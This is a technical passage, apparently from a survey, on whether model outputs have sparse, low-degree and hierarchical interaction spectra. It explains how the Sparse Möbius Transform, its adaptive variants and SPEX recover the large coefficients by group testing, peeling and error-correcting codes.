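A function can have some of these properties without the others. The parity of three words has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, so it is sparse and low degree, but it is not hierarchical because the words have no effect singly or in pairs. A more realistic example is a model that answers "yes" when at least 51 of 101 supporting reviews are visible. The individual reviews account for about 64% of the variance. Another 11% is split equally among all 166,650 triples, so no short list of interactions can capture it, even though it is all of order three.

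The Sparse Möbius Transform, the algorithm from Kang and colleagues' 2024 paper, relies on sparsity, and one version also relies on low degree. SPEX relies on both, and ProxySPEX adds hierarchy. For their proofs, Kang and colleagues assume that exactly K coefficients are nonzero and that these fall on sets drawn uniformly at random, either from all sets or from those with at most t features. They chose this assumption to study the basic difficulty of the problem, and note that an algorithm could use correlations between the locations as extra information. At 100 features and t = 5, about 95% of the eligible sets have exactly five features. A random draw would therefore give mostly five-way interactions without large coefficients on their subsets, which is nearly the opposite of what the hierarchy tests below found.

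### Exact transforms of small inputs

The most trustworthy test is to run the model on all 2ⁿ masks and compute every coefficient, because the result then doesn't depend on a search for the important ones. In 2024, Kang and colleagues did this with about 20 features for a tree-based model that diagnoses breast cancer, a BERT sentiment classifier and a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions. In all three cases, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients brought R² close to 1, and low-order coefficients were nearly always enough for a good fit.

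A few thousand is less than 1% of a million, but it is also roughly the number of low-order sets, since twenty features have 6,195 non-empty sets of up to four. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for low degree as for sparsity.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They selected ten words in each of 1,000 sentences and computed all 1,024 Möbius coefficients for each selection. On average, between 29 and 51 coefficients per sentence exceeded 5% of the largest one. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for the model that averaged 29. They also ignore coefficients below the threshold, which could still have a large combined effect. For example, 900 coefficients of the same sign, each 1% of the largest, would add up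 to nine times the largest. The researchers report that the coefficients below the threshold shrink roughly exponentially, which makes this unlikely.

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested newer language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They hand-picked ten words or phrases in each of 100 sentences and described the outputs with both AND and OR interactions. Across these models and several for images and 3D shapes, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, out of about 2,000, and did not change much with model size. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masks with an R² of 0.997.

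The fitting procedure favors explanations with few interactions. With about 2,000 coefficients and 1,024 outputs, infinitely many combinations of coefficients reproduce the outputs exactly. Zhang and colleagues choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute values, allowing a small error on each output. Still, 100 coefficients and a constant could not match 1,024 arbitrary numbers this well, so the outputs do have a short description.

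The fast transforms need a description that is short in a single basis, and this one may not be. Zhang and colleagues count an OR of five features as one term, but it has 31 nonzero Möbius coefficients, each +1 or −1.

### How much the low orders explain

Kang and colleagues ran the benchmark in the SPEX paper to compare explanation methods, but it also tests for low degree on slightly longer inputs. The R² of a Faith-Banzhaf surrogate of order ℓ is the share of the variance at orders up to ℓ. The surrogates are fitted by regression on sampled masks, so the true shares may be somewhat higher than the averages below.

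| Input | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |

The low-degree assumption holds very well for the film reviews, where the model is a small classifier (DistilBERT). It is a much rougher approximation for the question-answering tasks, where Llama-3.2-3B scores a written answer. In the shortest HotpotQA inputs, about 16% of the variance remains unexplained after fitting every interaction among up to four sentences. Fitting error is unlikely to explain most of this, because the experiment used more masks than the total number possible for an input of up to 14 sentences.

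Fourier coefficients can also make a function look low degree when the model's output on the full prompt depends on a large interaction. If an answer requires ten documents at once, a random mask keeps all ten in only one of 1,024 draws on average, so the interaction contributes less than a thousandth of its squared size to the variance.

### What SPEX kept on longer inputs

Beyond about 20 features, researchers can only count the coefficients that an algorithm recovers. For film reviews, Kang and colleagues report these averages:

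| Words | Fourier coefficients kept | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 |

The shortest reviews are not very sparse. On average, their 370 coefficients are 37% of all the coefficients that exist. The second row is much better evidence of sparsity, because about 209 coefficients explained 97% of the variance even though a 16-word review has 65,536 coefficients and a 31-word review has over two billion.

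After that, the number of coefficients and R² fall together. This is probably because SPEX finds fewer of the interactions in long reviews, not because a 1,500-word review contains fewer than a 12-word one. SPEX sorts the coefficients into 256 groups in three ways and recovers a coefficient when it dominates its group. In a long text, each group contains many more small coefficients, which together can hide a moderately large one. The settings also limit recovered interactions to about five features, so we can't tell from a SPEX spectrum whether interactions among more features matter.

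The 82 coefficients in the last row are therefore the ones SPEX detected. The missing 29% of the variance could come from thousands of small coefficients, from a few that SPEX missed, or from errors in the ones it found. The question-answering results have the same ambiguity. SPEX kept 36 coefficients on the longest DROP passages, with an R² of 0.55, and 73 on the longest HotpotQA inputs, with an R² of 0.63. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the underlying function is not sparse.

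### Measuring hierarchy

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the *direct subset rate*. Take the k largest Fourier coefficients and call the list of their sets 𝓕ₖ. For each set, find the fraction of its features that can be removed, one at a time, to leave another set on the list. The rate is the average of these fractions:

$$\text{DSR}(k) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{F}_k} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\{T \setminus \{i\} \in \mathcal{F}_k\}$$

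The empty set scores 1 by convention. In the paper's example, the list has four sets: ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so each of these also scores 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so {1, 3} scores 1/2. The direct subset rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

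They also use two related measures. The *staircase rate* is the share of sets that can be built up from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate set on the list. It is 1 in the example because {1, 3} can be reached through {1}. The *strong hierarchy rate* is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list. It is 3/4 in the example because {3}, a subset of {1, 3}, is not on the list.

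Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and ran SPEX on each until R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every k they tried. The staircase rate was close to 100%, and the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew but stayed high. In a separate test, they fitted boosted trees and kept only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the R² of the full tree model, which can have hundreds of thousands of coefficients. A few coefficients can therefore summarize the trees, but R² is still needed to measure how well the trees match the language model.

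The main problem with the hierarchy test is circularity. If SPEX never reached an R² of 0.9 on an input, there would be no spectrum to measure, so functions without sparse structure could not show up as counterexamples. The threshold is also demanding. In its original benchmark, SPEX averaged an R² of 0.76 on reviews of 256 to 511 words, about the length that Butler and colleagues used.

SPEX looks for each coefficient without checking for its subsets, so it does not assume hierarchy. But its decoder tolerates fewer errors for larger sets, so it is more likely to miss an isolated interaction of four or five features than an isolated pair. These misses raise all three rates.

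A high direct subset rate is also easy to get. Single features always score 1 when the empty set is on the list. If single features make up half of the list, an overall rate of 80% means the interactions average only 60%. The captioning inputs had 60 to 85 features, so a list of 200 sets can hold all the single features, and then every pair automatically scores 1. A fairer test would compare the rate with that of a random list containing the same number of sets of each size. The test also used only DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text.

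There is still good reason to expect hierarchical Fourier spectra. An AND of five documents has 32 equal Fourier coefficients, one for every subset, so its spectrum is perfectly hierarchical even though no smaller group of documents has any effect. Any model that combines a few pieces of evidence this way will score well. A hierarchical Fourier spectrum therefore doesn't mean that the individual documents affect the answer when the others are absent.

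### Why a trained network might have few interactions

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few AND interactions under three conditions. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masks that keep m features, minus the output on the empty input. If A_k is the sum of all Möbius coefficients of order k, then

$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A_k$$

So the average outputs determine the total effect at each order. The conditions are that there are no interactions above some order M, that ū(m) never falls as more features become visible, and that it doesn't fall too fast as features are hidden: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) for m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, the average score with half the words visible must be at least half the score with all of them visible. Under these conditions, A_k grows no faster than about n^p, apart from a correction to the exponent.

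A limit on the total also limits the number of large coefficients, provided that positive and negative coefficients don't cancel. Let η_k be the net effect A_k at order k divided by the sum of the absolute effects. Then at most |A_k|/(τ|η_k|) coefficients can have size τ or more. When cancellation is nearly complete, which the proof does not rule out, η_k is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar ratio, pooled over orders, and found an average of 0.376 on language models, with more than 96% of samples above 0.1. This is reassuring only for inputs of about ten features.

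The theorem's upper limits are several times the measured counts. For the three language models, Ren and colleagues calculated average limits of 184 to 293 salient interactions out of 1,024. They set M to 9 for ten words, which excludes only the interaction of all ten. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the condition that ū(m) never falls. The rest had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, and the theorem doesn't explain why this is still a small share of the 1,024.

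Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the output, tasks that depend on whether a count is odd or even, and an OR over many features, such as recognizing sky from any of many blue patches. Noise and counting are the most likely of these to cause problems with language models. Masking can also cause problems by creating small, spurious pairwise interactions.

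Butler and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) as theoretical support for low degree. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, occupy isolated points in parameter space when their output is sensitive to many parts of the input, so training tends to favor less sensitive functions. Sensitivity is related to degree because the influences of all the features add up to the sum of |T|·F(T)² over all sets T, which is small only when most of the variance is at low orders. This result describes a tendency in what transformers learn and does not set a maximum order for a particular prompt.

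The order of the interactions a network relies on can also change during training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give a mathematical account of two phases in how networks learn interactions. Zhang and colleagues observed these phases in an image classifier, which first weakened its medium- and high-order interactions, then strengthened them again as it overfitted. It is therefore less safe to assume low degree for a model that has overfitted its training data.

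### Testing the assumptions on a particular input

The evidence for long inputs is mixed, so the input at hand is worth checking. One way is to choose 12 features, leave everything else visible and run the model on all 4,096 masks of those features. This takes fewer runs than the main SPEX experiments used and gives an exact spectrum. Sorting the squared Fourier coefficients then shows how many are needed to reach 90% of the variance, and the three hierarchy rates can be computed without a search. It's best to repeat this with 12 features chosen at random, because features with high individual scores may not be typical.

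Low degree can be tested at any length without finding a single coefficient. Draw a random mask, then make a second one by keeping each digit with probability ρ and replacing it with a coin toss otherwise. Over many such pairs, the correlation between the two outputs is

$$\text{corr}(\rho) = \frac{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} \rho^{|T|} F(T)^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2}$$

With ρ = 1/2, a function without interactions gives a correlation of 0.5, and one made only of pairwise interactions gives 0.25. The shares in the table above imply about 0.45 for the shortest film reviews and 0.28 for the shortest HotpotQA inputs. With 2,500 pairs of masks, the sampling error is about 0.02, so the difference would be obvious. This test doesn't measure sparsity, since a thousand small pairwise interactions give the same correlation as one large one.

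A short list of interactions may mean that the model's output depends on only a few, or that the search missed others. To check, an analyst can add an artificial interaction to the recorded outputs, such as a parity function of three random features with a known coefficient, and run the recovery again. This needs no new model runs. If the algorithm misses the artificial interaction, it could also have missed real ones of the same size.

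The last check is to measure R² on fresh masks as the number of training masks grows. If R² keeps rising, the surrogate needed more data. If it levels off well below 1, the unexplained variance comes from noise or from structure that the method can't represent. Running the model again on some of the same masks measures the noise. If noise isn't the cause, larger features may help. Grouping sentences into a dozen passages makes an exact transform possible, but it hides the interactions within each passage.

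## The Sparse Möbius Transform: recovery by group testing

The Sparse Möbius Transform (SMT), which Kang and colleagues published in 2024, finds the large Möbius coefficients without listing every possible interaction. It runs the model on a structured set of masks, so that the coefficients add up in known ways, and then works out each coefficient from the sums.

Kang and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", keeping the four largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero. The values below are invented, but they combine in the same way as those in the paper's example.

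| Set of words | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|
| never | −2 |
| fails | −1 |
| never, fails | 5 |
| never, fails, impress | 1 |

The algorithm starts without knowing the sets or the values. It can only choose masks and read the outputs.

### Small transforms and aliasing

The first step is to pick b features to vary and keep all the others visible. This gives 2ᵇ masks, together called a subsample. Varying "never" and "fails" gives four outputs: 0 with both hidden, −2 with only "never" visible, −1 with only "fails" visible, and 3 with both visible. The ordinary Möbius transform of these four numbers is 0, −2, −1, 6.

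Each of the four results is a sum of coefficients of the full function. If B is the set of varied features and J is a subset of B, the result for J is

$$U(J) = \sum_{T:\ T \cap B = J} M(T)$$

The signal processing term for this is *aliasing*. In a small sample, some components are indistinguishable and appear as one. The 6 is the sum of 5 and 1 because the two sets each contain both varied words and differ only in "impress", which the subsample never hides.

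A second subsample varies "acting" and "impress" instead. Together, the two subsamples sort the four coefficients into groups in two different ways:

| Varied words | Group | Sum | Coefficients in the group | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | neither | 0 | none | zeroton |
| | "never" only | −2 | −2 | singleton |
| | "fails" only | −1 | −1 | singleton |
| | both | 6 | 5 and 1 | multiton |
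| acting, impress | neither | 2 | −2, −1 and 5 | multiton |
| | "acting" only | 0 | none | zeroton |
| | "impress" only | 1 | 1 | singleton |
| | both | 0 | none | zeroton |

A *zeroton* is a group with no nonzero coefficients, a *singleton* has exactly one, and a *multiton* has two or more. The two subsamples take eight queries, but only seven are unique because both subsamples include the complete sentence.

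The masks here hide at most b features, so the masked texts stay close to the original. The −2 in the second row is the effect of adding "never" to a sentence in which only "fails" is missing. The Möbius coefficient of "never" is the effect of adding it when every other word is hidden, and the −2 equals this coefficient only if the group contains nothing else. SMT therefore relies on sparsity to estimate how the model behaves on nearly empty texts from its outputs on nearly complete ones.

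### Identifying a singleton

The sums alone don't show which groups are singletons or which sets their coefficients belong to. To find out, SMT repeats each subsample with one more feature hidden throughout. This removes every coefficient whose set contains that feature. Let Uᵢ(J) be the group's sum when feature i is hidden, and compute

$$y_i = 1 - \frac{U_i(J)}{U(J)}$$

For a singleton, hiding a feature in its set reduces the sum to zero, so yᵢ = 1, while hiding any other feature leaves the sum unchanged, so yᵢ = 0. The list of yᵢ therefore gives the set in the same notation as a mask. In the group "never" only, the sum stays at −2 except when "never" is hidden, so the list is 001000.

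In the multiton that sums to 6, hiding "impress" removes the coefficient of 1 and leaves 5. The ratio is 5/6 and yᵢ is 1/6, so the group contains more than one coefficient. Any two different sets differ in at least one feature, and hiding that feature reveals the collision.

For six words, this takes seven versions of each subsample: the original and one with each word hidden. The total is 8 × 7 = 56 samples, only slightly fewer than the 64 for the full transform. The 56 include duplicates, since hiding "never" changes nothing in a mask that already hides it. With these two pairs of varied words, only 29 of the masks are different. The saving grows quickly with length because each additional word doubles the number of samples in the full transform but adds only one more version of each subsample in SMT.

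### Peeling

The singletons in the first subsample give the coefficients of "never" and "fails". The singleton in the second gives the coefficient of the triple, which is 1. The coefficient of the pair "never fails" is still missing because it shares a group with other coefficients in both subsamples.

SMT now knows the triple and its value, so it can subtract that value from every group that includes the triple, a step called *peeling*. In the first subsample, the group with the sum 6 drops to 5. Hiding "impress" now leaves the sum at 5, so every yᵢ is 0 or 1, and the group is a singleton containing only the pair. Each coefficient found can turn a multiton into a singleton, which yields another coefficient to subtract. Peeling continues until nothing is left or every remaining group is a multiton. The technique comes from fountain codes, which reconstruct a message from sums of its parts.

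A few subsamples are enough because of peeling. Suppose each subsample puts K coefficients at random into K groups. A given coefficient is alone in its group about 37% of the time, so three independent subsamples would isolate it at least once about 75% of the time, and about a quarter of the coefficients would be missing without peeling. Peeling recovers all of them from three subsamples with high probability, even if each subsample has somewhat fewer groups than there are coefficients.

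### Hiding features in pools

Most of the queries are repeats used to identify singletons. With 1,000 features, hiding them one at a time takes 1,000 extra versions of every subsample. Kang and colleagues reduce this number with *group testing*, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to screen American soldiers for syphilis.

Testing each soldier's blood separately was expensive, and few soldiers were infected. Dorfman suggested pooling blood from several soldiers and testing the pool. A negative result means nobody in the pool is infected, so only soldiers in a positive pool need individual tests. With 1,000 soldiers, 10 of them infected, and pools of 10, this takes 100 pooled tests and at most 100 individual ones, instead of 1,000.

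Hiding several features at once is a group test. An AND function becomes 0 if any of its features is hidden, just as a pool tests positive if any of its members is infected. If a singleton's sum drops to zero when a pool of features is hidden, the singleton has at least one feature in that pool.

For six words and a set of at most one word, Kang and colleagues give a design with three pools:

| Pool hidden | Her | acting | never | fails | to | impress |
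|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | |

Each word belongs to a different combination of pools, so three tests can replace six. If the sum drops to zero for pools 1 and 3 but not for pool 2, the word is "never". The design doesn't work for larger sets. The word "fails" is only in pool 1, so the sum for the pair "never fails" also drops to zero for just pools 1 and 3, and the tests can't distinguish the pair from "never" alone.

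Larger sets need more pools, but still far fewer than n. A test with two possible results can at best halve the number of candidate sets. There are about 8 trillion sets of five features out of 1,000, so telling them apart takes at least 43 tests. The minimum grows roughly as t log n, where t is the largest number of features in an interaction. For large n, known designs that draw pools at random come close to this minimum. The decoder then looks for a small set of features that explains the positive and negative results. Kang and colleagues use linear programming for this step.

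Dorfman's procedure chooses the second round of tests after seeing the results of the first. SMT fixes all its pools in advance, because hiding a pool tests every group of the subsample at once, and each group may contain a different set. Since the pools are fixed, all the model runs can also be done in parallel.

The subsamples also have to change when all interactions are small. If SMT varied 8 individual features out of 1,000, about 96% of the sets of five would contain none of them, so nearly all the coefficients would end up in one group. SMT therefore varies pools of features, and sorts each coefficient by which pools its set overlaps. The coefficients spread evenly across the groups if each set has a 50% chance of overlapping each pool. For sets of five, each feature should therefore have about a 13% chance of being in each pool.

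The proof that this works uses information theory. An optimal design needs almost exactly as many tests as there are bits of information in the unknown set, so nearly every test must provide a full bit. A test does this only if its result is like a fair coin toss, independent of the other results. The pools in such a design therefore also spread the coefficients evenly.

### What the theorems guarantee

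Kang and colleagues prove a theorem for each version. Both theorems use three subsamples with roughly K groups each and allow a failure probability proportional to 1/K.

| | Interactions of any size | Interactions of at most t features |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the K nonzero coefficients | Uniformly random among all sets | Uniformly random among sets of at most t features |
| Limits as n grows | K at most about 2^(n/3) | K polynomial in n; t at most about n^0.409 |
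| Samples | O(Kn) | O(Kt log n) |
| Computing time | O(Kn²) | K times a polynomial in n |
| Noise | None | None, or the model described below |

O(Kn) means that the number of samples is at most some constant times Kn. The limit is 2^(n/3) because the three subsamples must vary separate features, so each can vary at most a third of them. The exponent 0.409 comes from the group-testing results that the proof relies on.

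An earlier algorithm by Wendler and colleagues also needed O(Kn) samples, but its later masks depended on earlier outputs. Kang and colleagues present SMT as the first method to need only O(Kn) samples with all the masks fixed in advance. They also present it as the first method for the Möbius transform that both tolerates noise and uses a number of samples that grows more slowly than n.

The second theorem is the relevant one for explaining text, because the first describes functions quite unlike a language model's. The first theorem assumes that interactions are drawn uniformly from all subsets of the features, so with 100 features a typical interaction would involve about 50 of them, or half the text.

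The noise model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance to every sum U(J). The theorem also requires all nonzero coefficients to have the same absolute value, though Kang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of group-testing theory and expect that, in practice, it is enough for the coefficients to exceed a minimum size.

With noise, the ratios are no longer exactly 0 or 1, so SMT compares the absolute value of each repeated sum with a threshold to decide whether the coefficient is still present. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so it uses extra pools and a decoder that tolerates errors. It then checks the result on a second set of pools, each of which leaves a set of t features fully visible about half the time. If subtracting the proposed coefficient leaves only errors of the expected size, the group counts as a singleton. Both sets of pools grow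 as t log n, so noise increases the constant factor but not the rate of growth.

### Simulations and small real models

In simulations, Kang and colleagues generated functions that met the assumptions, with coefficient values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With 100 coefficients in random locations, the number of samples needed for perfect recovery grew linearly with n, as the first theorem predicts. At n = 1,000, they recovered the function perfectly from 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of all possible samples. Since there are about 10³⁰¹ masks, this is on the order of 100,000 queries. That many are easy to run on a synthetic function but a lot for explaining one answer from a language model. Their later SPEX experiments used 43,008 masks for inputs of this length.

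For interactions of limited size, the number of samples barely changed with n, which also agrees with the theory. Recovery was not consistently perfect, even with more samples. Kang and colleagues suggest that 1,000 features may be too few for the asymptotic results on group testing to apply fully. But 1,000 features is already a long input for this kind of explanation.

The noise test measured R² at different signal-to-noise ratios, using 500 features and 500 coefficients. It used 1,000 pools, twice the number of features, so it tested robustness to noise without any saving from group testing. With three subsamples of 256 groups each, about the fewest that can separate 500 coefficients, the test would require roughly 770,000 queries.

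SMT's clearest advantage is in computing time. In one timing experiment, SHAP-IQ and LASSO became infeasible above 100 features, while SMT continued to run. Separate timing tests ran SMT on up to 1,000 features. The low-degree version has a higher fixed overhead because it uses linear programming. These times exclude running a large model.

Kang and colleagues also compared SMT with marginal attributions on the three tasks they had used for their exact transforms: breast cancer diagnosis, now from 30 measurements; film reviews of 17 to 38 words; and multiple-choice questions about 15-sentence passages. They plotted each explanation's faithfulness, measured by R², against its number of terms. On the first two tasks, SMT was much more faithful than Shapley values, Banzhaf values or a first-order Faith-Banzhaf surrogate with the same number of terms. Its R² was up to about twice that of the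 Shapley and Banzhaf values. On the passages, SMT had little advantage, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

The comparison with Shapley and Banzhaf values favors SMT somewhat. Kang and colleagues kept the largest of those values unchanged, but for SMT they kept only the sets it had found and fitted new coefficients by regression on random masks. The Faith-Banzhaf surrogate also came from a regression, so it is the fairer baseline. Beating it shows that interactions improve the surrogate, but a regression on all pairs, which is feasible for 38 words, might find them just as well. Refitting can also hide errors in SMT's own coefficients, because it uses only the sets SMT found.

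### Nested interactions and noisy sums

Both theorems assume independent locations, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words with a strong pairwise interaction are likely to appear together in important triples. This correlation is a problem for SMT because nested sets tend to fall into the same groups.

With eight pools designed for sets of five, the coefficients for a single word and a pair containing it share a group about 38% of the time, because they fall into different groups only if some pool includes the other word in the pair but not the single word. If coefficients were spread evenly over the 256 groups, two of them would share a group about 0.4% of the time. Peeling can't separate two coefficients that share a group in all three subsamples. This happens about 6% of the time for the single word and the pair, and about 16% of the time for a set of four and a set of five that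 contains it.

Small sets also collect in one group. About a third of all single words, for example, are in none of the eight pools, so their coefficients all fall into that group. This problem doesn't show up under the assumption of uniform locations, which makes nearly all interactions five-way, but the trained models tested so far have much of their weight on single features and pairs. More pools would help, but each extra pool doubles the number of queries.

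The theorem also assumes that errors in the sums are independent and have equal variance, which is more favorable than real measurements. As with any Möbius coefficient, the error variance of U(J) doubles with each pool in J, so with eight pools the noisiest sum has 256 times the variance of the least noisy one. Different groups also share some errors. The many small coefficients of a real model are not independent noise either, because the same ones reappear each time SMT repeats a subsample.

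A year later, Kang and colleagues reported in the SPEX paper that this amplification of noise makes the Möbius algorithm fail in practice. The earlier results on real models are consistent with this finding, since they used short inputs and refitted coefficients. But given this finding, the simulations with 1,000 features are not evidence that SMT can explain a language model's answer to a prompt of that length. SPEX keeps the subsamples and the peeling but replaces the Möbius transform with the Fourier transform.

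### Adaptive recovery

In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) return to the Möbius basis and remove the assumption of random locations. They call the 2024 algorithm's independence assumptions restrictive and note that its guarantees are only asymptotic. To address this, they choose each mask using the earlier outputs.

Independent random masks work poorly with AND functions. Take a set of d features and a subset with one feature fewer, and suppose each mask keeps a feature with probability p. The overlap between the two AND functions, a measure similar to correlation, is √p. Standard methods for sparse recovery need this overlap to be small, which limits p to at most about 0.16. But only a mask that keeps the whole smaller set and hides the extra feature can distinguish the two sets, and the probability of such a mask is p^(d−1)(1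 − p). For d = 5 and p = 0.16, this is about one mask in 1,800. Raising p makes these masks more common but increases the overlap. The number of samples needed for the standard guarantees therefore grows exponentially with d.

The main algorithm, the Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform, repeatedly splits the unknown coefficients into two branches. In the film-review example, the full sentence gives 3, the sum of all the coefficients. Hiding "Her", "acting" and "never" gives −1, so the coefficients of sets containing none of these words sum to −1, and the rest sum to 4. In the first branch, hiding "fails" as well gives 0, so every set left in that branch contains "fails". Hiding "to" and "impress" instead of "fails" gives −1, so the coefficient of "fails" alone is −1. The algorithm subtracts this coefficient from later outputs and moves on to the other branch.

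Nested sets cause no special difficulty, because the algorithm keeps splitting a branch until only one candidate set remains. It needs O(Kt log(n/t)) queries to recover K coefficients on sets of at most t of the n features. Erginbas and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a factor of about log K. For 100 interactions of up to five features among 1,000, the algorithm takes at most about 5,000 queries. The disadvantage is that the queries must run one after another.

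A second version, the Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform, fixes the pools in advance and tests all surviving branches in parallel. It needs O(Kt² log n) queries, but the number of rounds grows only as t² log n, regardless of K.

Both algorithms drop a branch when its sum is zero, so they assume that the nonzero coefficients in a branch never cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely with real-valued outputs, but near-cancellation is a serious problem when the outputs are noisy. A positive word and a negative word of similar strength could make a branch look empty. Noise also makes empty branches look occupied, so the algorithm would keep splitting them. Erginbas and colleagues assume exact outputs and leave noise as an open question, but they suggest that robust group testing could help, particularly for the second algorithm.

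Tests of the fully adaptive algorithm used electronic circuits with up to 3,719 components and metabolic networks with up to 1,877 compounds. Each wire was a set of components, and each reaction was a set of compounds. A query returned the exact number of sets that lay entirely within a chosen selection. These tests included the overlapping, correlated sets that the 2024 theorems exclude. But every coefficient was +1, so none could cancel, and the queries had no noise. A language model's coefficients have both signs, and many are small but nonzero.

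## SPEX: recovering Fourier coefficients with error-correcting codes

SPEX finds large Fourier coefficients with the same basic strategy of grouping and peeling as the Sparse Möbius Transform (SMT). Kang and colleagues changed the design of the masks and the way of working out which features belong to a coefficient, mainly so that the search would still work when the sums are imprecise. The steps are:

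1. Draw three random matrices. Each one defines a batch of 2ᵇ masks, where b is a setting (8 in the main experiments).
2. Make further copies of each batch by flipping the same digits in all its masks. A BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code, determines which digits to flip in each copy.
3. Run the model on every mask and compute a small Fourier transform of each copy's outputs. This gives one sum per group of coefficients.
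4. For each group, compare the signs of its sums across the copies. If one coefficient dominates, a decoding algorithm turns the signs into the set of features it belongs to.
5. Estimate the coefficient, subtract it from every sum that contains it, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing new turns up.

### Random groups and sign changes

The matrix M has b rows and n columns of random zeros and ones, so each row randomly selects about half the features. SPEX makes one mask from each of the 2ᵇ subsets of rows by adding the rows in the subset digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A feature is visible in a mask if it appears in an odd number of those rows.

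The group of a set T depends on whether each row contains an odd or an even number of T's features. A *shift* p is a string of n digits that SPEX adds to every mask in a batch, which hides the visible features at the selected positions and reveals the hidden ones. It changes the sign of F(T) if it includes an odd number of T's features. With T written as a column of digits and all arithmetic modulo 2, the sum for group j under the shift p is

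$$U_p(j) = \sum_{T:\ MT = j} (-1)^{|p \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

To see how these sign changes identify a set, suppose there are three features and the only nonzero coefficients are F({1}) = 2 and F({2,3}) = −1. With all features hidden, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and with only feature 1 visible, it is −2 − 1 = −3. Take b = 1 and M = [1 0 0], so each batch has two masks. The sum for group 0 is half the total of the two outputs, and the sum for group 1 is half their difference.

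| Shift | Masks | Outputs | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000, 100 | 1, −3 | −1 | 2 |
| 100 | 100, 000 | −3, 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 010 | 010, 110 | 3, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 001, 101 | 3, −1 | 1 | 2 |

The two coefficients fall into different groups. In group 1, only shifting feature 1 changes the sign of the sum. Writing 1 for a change and 0 for no change gives 100, representing the set {1}. In group 0, shifting feature 2 or feature 3 changes the sign, which gives 011, representing the set {2,3}. The unshifted sums, 2 and −1, are the coefficients' values.

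With M = [1 1 0], the single row contains one feature from each set, so both coefficients fall into group 1 and the unshifted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Under the three shifts, the sum becomes −3, 3 and 3. If the group held only one coefficient, each shift would either keep or flip its sign, so every ratio to the unshifted sum would be 1 or −1. The ratios here are −3, 3 and 3, so there must be a collision. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) uses this test in the noiseless version of its algorithm. If the other matrix has already given F({1}) = 2, subtracting that coefficient's contribution leaves an unshifted sum of −1 and shifted sums of −1, 1 and 1. The ratios are now 1, −1 and −1, which again gives {2,3}.

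With three features, this saves no queries, because each matrix takes eight samples and only eight masks exist. The example only shows the mechanism, which saves queries when n is large.

Random rows also solve a problem with SMT's pools, where a word and a pair containing it share a group about 38% of the time. In SPEX, two sets share a group only if every row contains an even number of the features on which they differ. Each row has a 50% chance of this, so with b = 8 any two sets have a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a group, however much they overlap. The chance that they share a group in all three matrices is about 1 in 17 million. Shared groups tend to occur together, because if two words share a group, so do the two pairs formed by adding the same third word to each.

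Noise also affects every group sum equally. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², every group sum has an error variance of σ²/2ᵇ, because it is an average over the batch. In SMT the variance grows from group to group, and with eight pools the highest is 256 times the lowest.

### The cost of one shift per feature

The example used one shift per feature. With 1,000 features and b = 8, this would take 3 × 1,001 × 256 = 768,768 masks, roughly as many as SMT's noise test required at 500 features.

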